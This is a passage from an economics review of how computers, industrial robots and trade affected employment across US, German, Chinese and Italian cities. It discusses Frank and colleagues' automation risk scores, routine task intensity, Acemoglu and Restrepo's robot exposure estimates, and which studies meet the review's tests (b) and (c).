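Frank and colleagues then tested how well specialisation accounts for differences in expected job impact, their score for a city's automation risk. They fitted eight regressions, four of which show the main pattern.

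| Variables in the regression | Variation in predicted risk explained |
|---|---|
| Skill entropy alone | 20% |
| General city traits | 53% |
| General city traits and skill entropy | 60% |
| General city traits and all three specialisation measures | 66% |

The general traits are city size, household income, the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, economic output per person and the number of distinct occupations. Cities with more specialised skills tend to have lower predicted risk, and skill entropy explains more on its own than either of the other two specialisation measures. Adding variables to a regression always improves its fit to the cities used, so Frank and colleagues also fitted the model to a random half of the cities and tested it on the other half, 1,000 times. On average, adding the specialisation measures still explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation.

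The relationship between cities' automation risk scores and their skill entropy is weak evidence that specialisation protects jobs. Both measures come from the same local job shares and from O*NET ratings, so they would probably be related whatever happens to employment.

The kind of work in a city also predicts its risk score better than its degree of specialisation does. In Frank and colleagues' supplementary data, the share of "mental process" activities, such as analysing data and making decisions, correlates at −0.86 with predicted risk. This share alone therefore accounts for about 74 per cent of the variation (the square of the correlation), more than the largest of the eight regressions explains.

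Individual occupations, too, can be specialised and still easy to automate. Frank and colleagues ranked occupations by how narrow their skills are, with statisticians first and telemarketers second. Statisticians are more common in cities with low predicted automation risk, and telemarketers in cities with high predicted risk. Bookkeeping and billing clerks, whose work is largely routine, also rank near the top. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that dividing labour may help to identify routine tasks.

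### Why size, education and task mix are hard to separate

Larger cities have lower predicted risk in a regression on city size alone. The coefficient on size changes sign once the regression includes income, education and specialisation, which means that a large city has higher predicted risk than a small one with the same levels of all three.

Few such pairs exist, because larger cities tend to be more specialised and to have more graduates. The estimate depends heavily on unusual places, such as small university towns, and a small change in the list of variables can reverse the result. Frank and colleagues give this overlap between size, specialisation and education as one reason not to treat their regressions as evidence of cause and effect.

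The regressions can't distinguish between three explanations that have different implications for a town trying to reduce its risk of losing jobs to automation. If task mix protects jobs, a small town could benefit from attracting a research laboratory. If the protection comes from having many employers close together, the laboratory may do little for the rest of the town. If it comes from education, training residents might help more than attracting a particular industry.

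### Detroit and the San Francisco Bay Area

Frank and colleagues use Detroit and the San Francisco Bay Area to argue that specialisation alone doesn't explain resilience. Both were highly specialised, but Detroit, which specialised in making cars, declined, while the Bay Area, which specialised in information technology, continued to prosper after the dot-com crash. Car making involves much more routine physical work than software development does.

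But the comparison can't show how much of Detroit's decline was due to automation. Detroit's carmakers also lost their dominance of the US market, which would have eliminated jobs even if their factories had not changed.

Detroit's risk score is surprisingly low. In 2014 the Detroit metro scored 0.596, the 48th lowest of 380 cities and slightly below Chicago. San Francisco scored 0.558. Detroit's score may be low partly because it covers only the jobs the city still has. When a factory closes, its assembly workers drop out of the calculation, and the city's average risk falls if their jobs were riskier than the rest. A low score can therefore be a sign of past job losses as well as of resilience.

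### Task mix and actual job growth

Kok and ter Weel (2014), in *Cities, Tasks and Skills*, studied actual employment instead of predicted risk in the 168 largest US cities from 1990 to 2009. They asked which tasks benefit from being close to each other. Technology allows firms to move some tasks elsewhere, but others still require proximity.

According to the blog Overcoming Bias, Kok and ter Weel used data on about 140,000 workers in 326 jobs, with weights for 41 kinds of task. They treated two tasks as connected if cities that did more of one usually did more of the other. Cities with a higher share of connected tasks had faster employment growth. The result held when they accounted for industry mix, the decline of routine work and the advantages that skilled workers gain from cities.

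This suggests another way a city's task mix could protect its jobs. An employer may keep a task in the city because it depends on other work nearby, even if the task itself isn't especially analytic. But tasks can also occur in the same cities without depending on each other. Ship repair and customs inspection, for example, both need a port. Kok and ter Weel's result also concerns employment growth in general, so it doesn't show whether cities with connected tasks lost fewer jobs when the same machine arrived, which test (c) requires.

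### How innovation changes work within occupations

The mix of tasks done in a city can change even if its residents keep the same occupations. For example, an administrative assistant may spend less time filing papers and more time analysing data. *The Impact of Within-Occupation Technological Change on Spatial Sorting and Wage Inequality* (Roncone, 2025), a University of Bologna working paper, examines whether innovation is linked to such changes and whether the link is stronger in densely populated places.

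Roncone compared O*NET's ability ratings for 430 occupations in 2008 and 2017, and summarised them as five scores, one for mental work and four for other kinds. An occupation's shift towards mental work is the change in its mental score minus the average change in the other four. If the mental score rises by 0.2 and the others fall by 0.1 on average, the shift is 0.3. For each of 741 commuting zones, Roncone averaged these shifts across the local mix of jobs, and used local industries to estimate how strongly new patents affected the zone.

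Zones more exposed to new patents had larger shifts towards mental work. To reduce the risk that recent local changes explained both, Roncone predicted recent patent exposure from breakthrough patents of the 1980s and 1990s. Patent exposure and the shift towards mental work are each measured from 0 for the lowest zone to 1 for the highest. In zones with a metropolitan area, 0.1 more patent exposure went with a shift about 0.044 larger. In other zones the difference was 0.003, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data are less accurate for rural zones, which may explain some of the gap between the two results.

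Density had no detectable effect of its own once Roncone adjusted for education, occupations and other local conditions. It seemed to matter only by strengthening the link between innovation and mental work.

Roncone measured how each occupation changed nationally and assumed it changed the same way in every zone, so the local figures differ only because zones have different mixes of jobs. The results show that dense, innovative places had more workers in occupations that were shifting towards mental work, but not whether an accountant's job changed more in Boston than in rural Kansas. Atalay and colleagues did find local differences within occupations in the job advertisements, but they didn't track how those differences changed over time.

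Roncone also found that zones with larger shifts towards mental work had faster employment growth, almost entirely among college graduates. The wages of workers with no more than a high school diploma fell by 0.4 per cent for every 10 per cent increase in a zone's exposure to the shift. About 80 per cent of their wage losses came from lower pay within the same detailed occupations, so most of the losses would not appear in a count of jobs.

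## What computers did to cities with much routine work

Computers became cheap across the United States at about the same time, but some places had far more work that computers could do than others. Economists have used this difference to measure how computers affected local employment, whereas Frank and colleagues' risk scores could only predict such effects. Much of this research builds on *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2013), which follows US commuting zones from 1980 to 2005.

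### How routine a place was

Autor and Dorn first scored each occupation by how routine it was. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015), in *Untangling Trade and Technology*, describe the method and apply it to later years. It uses Labor Department ratings from 1977, on a scale from 0 to 10:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

RTI stands for routine task intensity. Economists call non-routine mental tasks "abstract" and non-routine manual tasks "manual". The ratings in this example are invented.

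| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Manager | 2 | 1 | 8 | −1.39 |
| Home carer | 2 | 4 | 2 | −1.39 |

The manager's score is low because of the job's abstract tasks, and the home carer's because of manual tasks. But Frey and Osborne put personal care aides at high risk of automation.

Autor and Dorn then ranked the occupations and labelled as routine the highest-ranked ones that together made up a third of employment in 1980. A commuting zone's routine share is the percentage of its workers in those occupations. The average share in 1980 was therefore 33 per cent, and a zone at the 75th percentile had a share 6 percentage points higher than one at the 25th.

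A place's routine share may reflect recent events. If a bank opens a large back office in a city, the city's routine share rises, and the bank's later fortunes will affect local employment whether or not computers do. Autor and Dorn therefore used an *instrument*, a variable that predicts a place's routine share but should have no connection with such events. Theirs comes from the industries that each place had in 1950:

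predicted routine share = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 1950) × (routine share of that industry in other states in 1950)

This has the same form as a shift-share measure. Suppose half of insurance workers and a tenth of farm workers were in routine occupations. A zone with 30 per cent of its jobs in insurance and 70 per cent in farming would have a predicted routine share of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 per cent.

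The instrument grows weaker with time. In 1950, one extra point of predicted routine share went with about one extra point of actual routine share, but by 2000 it went with only 0.27 of a point. Using industries from 1950 also doesn't rule out every other explanation, because an old factory town may have worn-out buildings or few graduates as well as routine jobs. To reduce this problem, Autor, Dorn and Hanson adjust for each zone's factory employment, education and several other traits.

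### Large office cities were routine cities too

*The Geography of Trade and Technology Shocks in the United States* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) maps routine shares for 1990. The zones with the highest shares included industrial places such as Cleveland, Detroit and Milwaukee, but also New York, Chicago, Dallas and Los Angeles. Many of the routine jobs were in factories in the industrial places, and in banks, insurers and other offices in the largest cities. Routine shares change slowly, so the ranking in 1980 was probably similar.

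The table compares all zones with the quarter that have the highest routine shares. A small rural zone counts as much as New York in the averages.

| Share of working-age residents with | All zones | Zones with the highest routine shares |
|---|---|---|
| Routine clerical or sales jobs | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| Routine production jobs | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Non-routine mental jobs | 20.3% | 23.1% |
| Non-routine manual jobs | 26.1% | 22.3% |

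Places with a lot of routine work also had more non-routine mental work than average. An insurer's head office, for example, employs actuaries and managers as well as filing clerks. In 1990, analytic and routine cities were often the same cities, although the claim that analytic cities resist automation is based on the idea that they are opposites.

By 2014, however, larger cities had slightly less routine mental work than smaller ones in Frank and colleagues' data. Larger cities may therefore have low risk scores partly because they had already lost clerical jobs, much as Detroit's score doesn't include the factory jobs that are gone.

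### More jobs at the top and bottom, fewer in the middle

Autor and Dorn found that places with a high share of routine work adopted computers faster after 1980 and lost more of their routine jobs. In these places, workers without a college education moved into service jobs such as cleaning, food service and home care. Wages grew most at the top and bottom of the pay scale, and skilled workers moved in.

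Economists call this pattern *job polarisation*. Clerical and factory jobs mostly paid middling wages, so when they disappeared, a larger share of the remaining jobs was either well paid or badly paid.

Autor and Dorn argue that computers in offices and factories create work for cleaners and waiters by making goods cheaper. In their explanation, people spend some of the money they save on services, which still need workers on the spot, because they don't want ever more goods in place of haircuts and restaurant meals.

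Polarisation also occurred outside the United States. Davis, Mengus and Michalski describe it as universal across the cities they studied, but with larger shocks in some sizes of city than in others. In France from 1994 to 2015, according to VoxEU's *Cities and labour market polarisation*, the largest cities gained roughly two high-paid jobs for every low-paid one, while in small cities the ratio was roughly reversed. In the large cities, the high-paid jobs mostly replaced the better-paid jobs in the middle.

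A large city and a small town may therefore both lose their middling jobs but end up with very different kinds of work. A count of total jobs would not show this difference.

### Computers and Chinese imports

Many factory towns lost jobs in the 1990s and 2000s, and computers and Chinese competition were both possible causes. China's share of US spending on goods rose from less than 0.2 per cent in 1987 to 4.8 per cent in 2007. If the same places had faced both, economists would have struggled to separate the effects.

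Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured each zone's exposure to Chinese imports by dividing each industry's import growth among zones according to where its US workers were. In the 1990s, exposure rose by $2,330 per worker around Providence, an old manufacturing centre in Rhode Island, but by only $170 around New Orleans.

One study found almost no correlation between a commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its share of routine jobs, after weighting zones by population. Chinese imports mainly competed with makers of furniture, toys, clothes and shoes, which employ few clerks. Many zones with a high share of routine jobs had offices or highly mechanised factories instead.

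Autor, Dorn and Hanson then estimated both effects together for 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people with a job by 0.83 percentage points. Exposure typically differed between zones by about $1,100 per decade, which corresponds to a drop of about 0.9 points in that share.

Imports also reduced employment in a wider range of occupations than computers did. Production workers held only about half of the factory jobs lost to imports, and managers, professionals and technicians held almost 40 per cent. When a furniture factory closes, its designers and accountants lose their jobs along with its assembly workers, so non-routine mental work gives them little protection.

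### Did routine places lose jobs overall?

Autor, Dorn and Hanson found a clear loss of routine jobs to computers but no clear loss of jobs overall. For each extra percentage point of routine share, the share of working-age people in routine jobs fell by an additional 0.36 points per decade. The share in non-routine mental jobs rose by 0.15 points and the share in non-routine manual jobs by 0.01, though both gains could be due to chance. Together, these changes lowered total employment by about 0.2 points, which could also be due to chance.

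Autor, Dorn and Hanson call the effect on total employment largely neutral, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss. The routine shares of zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles differed by about 3.65 points on average in this period. Multiplying this gap by the estimate gives a loss of about 0.8 points per decade in the more routine zone, nearly as large as the typical loss from Chinese imports. The 95 per cent margin of error runs from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 1 point.

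The estimated loss falls to 0.2 points without imports in the equation. When Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured routine shares separately for manufacturing and for other employers, the two estimates together came to a gain of about 0.4 points, again well within the margin of error. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the mix of jobs changed than that the total changed by any particular amount. Like other comparisons between places, they also miss any effect that computers had on all places alike.

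### From the factory to the office

The effect of computers moved from factories to offices. In the 1980s, places whose factories relied heavily on routine work lost production jobs. This effect weakened in the 1990s and was statistically indistinguishable from zero between 2000 and 2007.

Outside manufacturing, by contrast, the effect grew each decade. One extra percentage point in the routine share of non-manufacturing jobs lowered the share of working-age people in those routine jobs by 0.08 points in the 1980s, 0.18 in the 1990s and, at a ten-year rate, 0.28 in the 2000s.

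Factories may have kept automating even as the effect there faded. The routine share broadly measures work that computers could take over, and it is a weak indicator of which factories bought industrial robots.

The shift affected which cities were exposed. By the 2000s, clerical jobs were disappearing fastest, including those in cities of insurers and banks that might have seemed safer than factory cities in the 1980s. A city's record in one wave of automation is therefore a poor guide to the next, even if its mix of jobs has barely changed.

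### Why expensive cities replaced more office workers

*IT and Urban Polarization* (Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro, 2021) attributes part of this change to housing costs. A computer costs about the same in New York as in a small town, but a clerk in New York needs higher pay to cover the rent. Suppose a clerk costs $60,000 a year in New York and $40,000 in a small town, and a system able to do the clerk's work costs $50,000. Only the New York employer saves money by buying it. If the price falls to $30,000, both save money, but the New York employer saves three times as much.

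To test this, Eeckhout and colleagues used data on information technology (IT) at more than 200,000 US workplaces in 2015. Workplaces in cities with higher rents had larger IT budgets per worker. In New York and San Francisco, IT spending per worker was over 50 per cent higher than in cities like Janesville and Springfield. The pattern remained when they accounted for differences between firms, so it doesn't just reflect the kind of company that chooses to be in New York.

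An IT budget covers much besides automation, such as laptops for designers. Eeckhout and colleagues therefore also looked at software that combines a firm's accounts, personnel records and other data in one system, which reduces the need for clerks. They found a similar but weaker result, from a much smaller sample.

In 1990, cities with higher rents had a larger share of routine mental jobs than cities with lower rents, according to census data in the American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026), a summary of the version published in January 2026. By 2015, they had a smaller share. Bookkeepers, administrative assistants and data entry clerks all became scarcer in high-rent cities relative to low-rent ones.

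#### What the elasticities mean

Eeckhout and colleagues built a model of how firms choose between workers and IT, and how workers choose occupations and cities. Its most important numbers are two *elasticities of substitution*, which measure how strongly firms change their mix of IT and labour when the relative price of the two changes.

The elasticity of substitution between IT and routine mental work is 2.5, so if IT becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to clerks, firms use about 2.5 per cent more IT per clerk. For non-routine mental work, such as science and engineering, the elasticity is 0.87, so if IT becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to engineers, firms use only about 0.87 per cent more IT per engineer.

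When the elasticity of substitution between IT and labour is above 1, a fall in the price of IT leads firms to buy so much more of it that workers' share of the budget shrinks. Economists then call IT a substitute for labour. When the elasticity is below 1, the extra IT doesn't outweigh the lower price, so workers' share grows, and economists call IT a complement to labour.

The model uses a 65 per cent fall in IT prices between 1990 and 2015. The table shows how this would affect a firm if pay stayed the same.

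| Type of work | Elasticity | Amount of IT per worker | IT spending relative to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine mental | 2.5 | 13.8 times as much | 4.8 times as much |
| Non-routine mental | 0.87 | 2.5 times as much | 0.87 times as much |

The elasticity for non-routine mental work is only a little below 1. On this estimate, cheaper IT helped scientists and engineers slightly but displaced many clerks. These estimates apply to the IT of that period. A technology that could do more of an engineer's work would have a higher elasticity for engineers.

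#### How much cheaper IT explains

Eeckhout and colleagues ran the model again with IT prices fixed at their 1990 level to estimate the effect of falling IT prices. They concluded that cheaper IT explains about 30 per cent of the difference between expensive and cheap cities in the decline of routine mental jobs.

One possible cause is that employers moved office jobs instead of automating them. Autor and Salomons note that call-centre and data-entry workers rarely need to meet anyone in person, so firms can put them outside expensive cities. A bank that moves 500 clerical jobs from Manhattan to a cheaper city reduces New York's share of routine jobs just as replacing them with software would, but the jobs still exist. Technology may also encourage such moves. In Eeckhout and colleagues' model, better IT shifts the kinds of labour it easily replaces towards cheaper places.

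The 2021 draft also restricts most of its analysis to people aged 25 to 54 who worked full-time all year. This works for studying which jobs people have, but it leaves out the clerks who lost their jobs and didn't find full-time work. The results therefore show that expensive cities shed routine office work faster, but not whether they kept more people in work.

Expensive cities, where scientists and engineers are common, replaced office workers with IT more readily than cheaper cities did. If these cities were resilient, it was because other jobs grew there, not because they automated less office work.

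### Who gains when a city adapts

New jobs don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. The table shows Autor, Dorn and Hanson's estimates for different groups between 1990 and 2007. Each number is the change per decade in the percentage of the group with that kind of job, for each extra percentage point of routine share in a zone.

| Group | Routine jobs | Non-routine mental jobs | Non-routine manual jobs | All jobs |
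|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.32 | +0.35 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Women | −0.44 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| Under 40 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 40 and over | −0.43 | −0.11 | +0.12 | −0.42 |

All four groups lost routine jobs. Among men and younger people, gains in non-routine mental jobs made up for most or all of the loss. Women had no such gain, and their employment in a zone at the 75th percentile of routine share fell by about 1.8 percentage points per decade relative to a zone at the 25th percentile.

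Most of these women did not appear in the unemployment figures. Their unemployment rate hardly changed, but the share who neither had a job nor looked for one rose. In a study of unemployment alone, cities with much routine work would have seemed to cope well.

The data compare groups in different years and don't follow individuals, so they don't show whether a man who lost a factory job in Cleveland later became a manager there. The new managers might have been recent graduates, or some of the skilled workers who Autor and Dorn found were moving to cities with much routine work.

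Education seems to have affected which jobs people got more than whether they had one. The estimated fall in employment was similar for people with at least a year of college (0.29 points) and people with none (0.34). Any gains were in non-routine mental jobs for people with college and in manual jobs, many of them badly paid, for people without, but these gains were small and could be due to chance.

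#### City workers without a degree

In *Work of the Past, Work of the Future*, Autor (2019) looks more closely at how city dwellers without a college degree moved from office and factory work into low-paid services. Autor and Salomons add that since 1980 the pay advantage of living in a city has grown for college graduates and shrunk substantially for everyone else.

Clerks without a degree once earned much more in a large city than they would have in a small town, which gave them a good reason to put up with high rents, but cleaners and security guards have less reason to do so.

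Some of the change may have come about because more Americans go to college now than in 1980, which makes people without a degree a smaller and different group. The effect of computers is also hard to separate from other influences on city wages, such as trade and weaker unions.

Cities with many graduates can therefore do well on average while their other residents gain little. Suppose a city loses 10,000 clerical jobs and gains 6,000 jobs for analysts and 4,000 for cleaners. Total employment is unchanged, and the share of non-routine mental work has risen. The former clerks are unlikely to become analysts without retraining, so many will have to compete for the cleaning jobs, leave the city or stop working.

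In their 2021 draft, Eeckhout and colleagues found that nearly all of the variation in US wages was within cities rather than between them, and that wages were more unequal in larger cities. A city's average wage is therefore a poor measure of how its clerks fared.

#### Higher requirements for the same job

Workers can also lose out when a job survives but its requirements rise. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used online job ads to compare US metros after the 2008 recession. Employers raised their skill requirements more in metros that the recession hit harder. The increases were largest in routine mental occupations and coincided with more investment in equipment, including computers.

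Employers' higher requirements were still in place at the end of 2015. If employers had become choosier only because so many people were looking for work, they should have relaxed these requirements as the labour market recovered. Hershbein and Kahn therefore argue that the recession sped up a lasting change, in which firms bought new technology and hired more skilled people to work with it.

An employer that used to advertise for a clerk with a high school diploma might now want a university graduate who can analyse data. Employment statistics would still count one clerical job, even though the previous clerk could no longer get it. However, employers may hire people with fewer qualifications than they advertise for.

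### Which tests the studies meet

Autor and Dorn's study and their follow-up with Hanson meet test (b) because they compare actual employment in places with different exposure to computers. They show a loss of routine jobs, but not of jobs overall.

The study by Eeckhout and colleagues only partly meets test (b). It links expensive cities to both higher IT spending and a faster decline in routine office jobs, but its spending data come from a single year and its causal estimate depends on the model. Autor's 2019 study and the French research describe how jobs changed without isolating the effect of a technology. Hershbein and Kahn compare places by the severity of a recession, so their results are only indirect evidence about automation.

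None of these studies meets test (c). Autor, Dorn and Hanson come closest because they adjust for the share of college-educated residents, but they don't test whether the same share of routine work did less damage in places with more non-routine mental work. The data should allow such a test, since places like Cleveland and New York both had a lot of routine work in 1990 but differed greatly in the kinds of work their other residents did.

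## What industrial robots did to cities with much factory work

Industrial robots do routine physical work, so they affected different cities from those where computers replaced clerks. Most research on their effects uses data from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that surveys robot suppliers. The federation defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled machine that people can reprogram for several tasks, such as welding, painting, assembly or packing. Looms and cranes don't count because they have a single purpose or need an operator.

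The United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. The main users were makers of cars, electronics, plastics, chemicals and metal goods. Across industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo found almost no correlation between robot adoption and the share of routine jobs (−0.01). A city full of banks and insurers could therefore have a lot of routine work but hardly any robots.

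### How Acemoglu and Restrepo measured exposure

Acemoglu and Restrepo first calculated how quickly each industry adopted robots between 1993 and 2007:

adoption = (new robots / workers in 1990) − (output growth) × (robots in 1993 / workers in 1990)

The second term subtracts the robots an industry would have added just by growing. Suppose an industry with 1,000 workers has 10 robots and increases its output by 50 per cent. It would need 5 more robots to keep making its goods in the same way. If it adds 12, its adoption is 7 robots per thousand workers.

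"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" averages each industry's robot adoption across Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, then weights those averages by each US commuting zone's industry shares in 1970, before robots could have changed them. It leaves out Germany, which was so far ahead in adopting robots that it might be a poor guide to American factories.

In much of the United States, exposure rose by 0.3 to 0.7 robots per thousand workers, but in parts of Texas and the old industrial belt around the Great Lakes it rose by 5 to 10. Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, had about one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, at the 25th. The ten most exposed zones included Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw in Michigan, Lorain and Defiance in Ohio, and Wilmington in Delaware.

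### The effect of one more robot

Between 1990 and 2007, each extra robot per thousand workers on this European-based measure lowered the share of people with a private-sector job by 0.45 percentage points. The same increase went with about 1.15 extra robots per thousand workers in the United States, so the effect of one extra American robot per thousand workers is 0.45 / 1.15 = 0.39 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.57). Hourly wages fell by 0.77 per cent. The job and wage effects are both relative to zones with less exposure.

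The employment estimate amounts to about six local jobs lost per robot. Because many residents don't work, one more robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 more per thousand residents. That increase lowers employment by 3.9 people per thousand residents. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people. The total loss can be larger because people who lose their jobs or take pay cuts spend less in local shops and on local builders.

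Detroit had the highest exposure to robots of any zone, about nine robots per thousand workers above that of West Palm Beach, Florida. If the effect is proportional, robots lowered Detroit's employment rate by about 4 percentage points relative to West Palm Beach's. Yet Detroit's predicted risk was among the lower ones for US metros in Frank and colleagues' scores for 2014.

Car making explains two-thirds of the variation in exposure to robots between zones, so a separate slump in car towns could distort the estimate. But when Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects separately, they also found losses from robots outside car making. Robots in car factories lowered the employment rate by 0.46 points and robots in other industries lowered it by 0.37, a difference that could be due to chance. The losses were smaller over the longer period from 1990 to 2014, at 0.25 points per American robot.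 Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages kept falling in the affected places and that this may have brought back some jobs.

#### Who lost work

Job losses were largest among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. Men's employment fell more than women's (by 0.57 points compared with 0.34 on the European-based measure), and women's losses were mostly outside manufacturing. About three-quarters of the additional people without a job had stopped looking for one, so a city's unemployment rate would have excluded most of them.

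Robots also differed from computers in their effect on educated workers. Employment fell among people with and without college degrees, and people with a master's degree or doctorate did not gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this surprising and suggest that weaker local spending reduced demand for these workers, or that robots don't make highly educated workers more productive the way other computer technology does. No group of occupations clearly gained jobs in the exposed zones.

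Growth in non-routine mental work large enough to replace the lost factory jobs should have appeared in these results. But the results are averages across all zones, so they don't rule out such growth in a few cities with unusually many analysts and managers.

### Germany lost factory jobs but not jobs overall

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to 402 German local labour markets from 1994 to 2014, using social security records for nearly all private-sector employees. The average area gained about 4.6 robots per thousand workers. The most exposed areas were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have factories.

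Each additional robot went with about 1.7 fewer factory jobs and 2.0 more jobs elsewhere in the local economy, a net gain of 0.3.

The loss of factory jobs and the gain in other jobs are both less certain than they look. Areas with similar industries tend to suffer the same shocks, so the 402 areas provide less information than 402 independent ones would. Dauth and colleagues calculated wider margins of error to allow for this, and with those margins neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

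In German areas, the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers on total employment ranges from a loss of about 0.3 per cent to a gain of about 0.4 per cent. The corresponding US estimate is a loss of roughly 1 per cent. German areas may have lost a few jobs overall, but a loss as large as the American one is unlikely.

Nearly nine-tenths of the jobs gained outside manufacturing were in business services, which include cleaning and security as well as information technology, so analytic jobs did not necessarily offset the factory losses. Some of the gain may also have been existing work that was reclassified. If a carmaker dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company, the statistics show fewer factory jobs and more service jobs, even if the same number of people clean the factory. Dauth and colleagues note that German firms have contracted out more of their work and that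 automation may have accelerated this.

### Why the two countries differed

Dauth and colleagues tracked individual workers and found that people who already had factory jobs in 1994 were more likely to stay at the same plant if their area was more exposed to robots. About three-quarters of this effect came from people who changed occupation within the plant. Their new occupations usually paid better and involved less routine work. Workers who had to leave their employer typically lost earnings and did not easily recover them.

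Labour protection may explain part of this. Dismissals are costly in Germany, and unions and works councils can bargain with employers to avoid them. When Dauth and colleagues divided the country by union membership, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall in factory employment of about 0.75 per cent where membership was low and 0.26 per cent where it was high. In the high-membership areas, existing workers were also about twice as likely to be kept on because of robots. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the factory losses differed, and the areas may have differed in ways other than union membership.

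Young people did much of the adjusting to robots. Factories in exposed areas hired fewer of them, and more of them started their careers in services. The share of workers under 30 with a university degree rose faster in these areas, while the share with an apprenticeship fell. This made the change less visible, because a young person who becomes an accountant instead of a machinist is not counted as having lost a job to a robot.

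Demand may also help explain why service jobs grew in Germany. Robots in car factories accounted for that growth, whereas robots in other industries displaced factory workers without a comparable gain in service jobs. Germany exports many cars, so its carmakers could sell more as their costs fell, and Dauth and colleagues suggest that this made the productivity effect larger. Robots also didn't lead to mass layoffs in Germany, so local businesses were less likely to lose customers.

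These explanations mostly concern employers, labour institutions and export markets, and none requires a city to have had many analysts or managers before the robots arrived. Dauth and colleagues adjust for each area's initial shares of graduates and business services, but their main results don't show whether areas with more of either coped better with the same number of robots.

### Physical work outside factories

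Industrial robots can do little of the work of plumbers or home carers, whose surroundings keep changing. In both countries, industries outside manufacturing used far fewer robots.

Workers whose tasks robots can't do can still lose their jobs because of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found lower employment in construction, retail and personal services in US areas more exposed to robots, which they attribute to lower local incomes. A welder who loses a factory job may put off building an extension, leaving a bricklayer with less work even though no robot can lay the bricks. In Germany, however, the effect on construction employment was close to zero.

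The evidence is thinner for care and repair work. Employment in the US sector that includes health care rose with robot exposure in some versions of the analysis, but the estimates were imprecise and depended on the method. The results do not suggest that robots took over care work on any scale.

Warehouse work is less routine than factory work but more routine than care work. Robots can stack boxes or pack identical goods, and workers who handle materials were among those who lost jobs in the United States. Picking assorted items from a crowded shelf is less routine. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a report that robots can move six times as many boxes as people in the same time, but speed at one task doesn't show how many warehouse jobs will disappear.

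Driving is even further from the work these studies cover. Counts of industrial robots don't include self-driving cars and lorries, and the studies' employment data end between 2007 and 2019, when driverless taxis operated in very few places. The estimates therefore can't show what will happen to a city with many drivers, because self-driving vehicles would threaten those jobs even if the effect of factory robots stayed the same.

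### Chinese workers in exposed cities

China had few robots before 2010 but then installed them quickly. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) followed about 7,100 people in 127 Chinese cities from 2010 to 2016. All were aged 16 to 59 and had paid jobs outside farming at the start. The study calculated each city's exposure to robots from its industries in 2000 and the number of robots each industry later used nationally. As in the US study, robot adoption in Europe served as the instrument.

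The study follows the same people over time and compares those in cities where robot exposure rose more with those in cities where it rose less. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered the probability of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, mostly through higher unemployment. Among people who kept working, hourly pay fell and working hours rose, each by about 8 per cent. Pay and hours are self-reported, so they are less reliable than the German records. The estimates also cover only a few years, which is too short for many new industries to develop.

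Losses were larger for people with less education. The fall was 7.2 points among people with at most a middle school education and smaller among high school graduates. People with at least three years of college had no statistically significant loss.

This finding supports one version of the claim about cities. If robots mostly displace people with little education, a city with many graduates will lose a smaller share of its jobs simply because fewer of its residents are at risk. Suppose graduates lose no jobs. If one city's share of graduates is 20 percentage points higher than another's, and its share of people with no more than a middle-school education is 20 points lower, its loss would be about 1.4 points smaller (0.2 × 7.2).

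Giuntella and colleagues compared people by their own education, not by the education of the city around them, so their result doesn't show that a factory worker is safer in a city with more graduates. Such a city could lose fewer jobs on average while its assembly workers fared as badly as those elsewhere. The Chinese result also differs from the American one, where employment fell among graduates too.

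"City" has a broader meaning here than in the US studies. A Chinese prefecture-level city includes the surrounding countryside, and 41 per cent of workers in the average city in this sample were in farming.

### Italian cities compared with the rest of the country

Researchers in Italy more directly compared the effect of robots in cities with their effect elsewhere. They used the national labour force survey for 2009 to 2019 to calculate the share of people in each province who had a job. No one counts robots by province, so they divided the national total according to each province's share of factory employment, machine operators and homes with broadband, then calculated the number of robots per factory employee.

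Their equation had essentially this form:

employment rate = a + b × robots + d × city + e × (robots × city) + other local traits + error

"City" is 1 for the most populous provinces and 0 for the rest. The test has the same form as test (c), but uses population instead of the share of non-routine mental work. If cities cushion the effect of robots, e should be positive.

Employment was higher in cities than elsewhere, but it fell with robot use by about the same amount in both. The difference between the declines was statistically insignificant whether the researchers counted the top 25, 20 or 10 per cent of provinces as cities, and also when they used the growth in robots instead of their number. They could have missed a small protective effect in cities, but they found no sign of a large one.

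The mix of jobs changed in different ways. The table shows whether each group's share of employment rose or fell with robot use.

| Group | Cities | Other provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled (machine operators, assemblers, basic manual jobs) | Fell | Fell |
| Middle-skilled (all other occupations) | No clear change | No clear change |
| High-skilled (managers, professionals, technicians) | Rose | No clear change |

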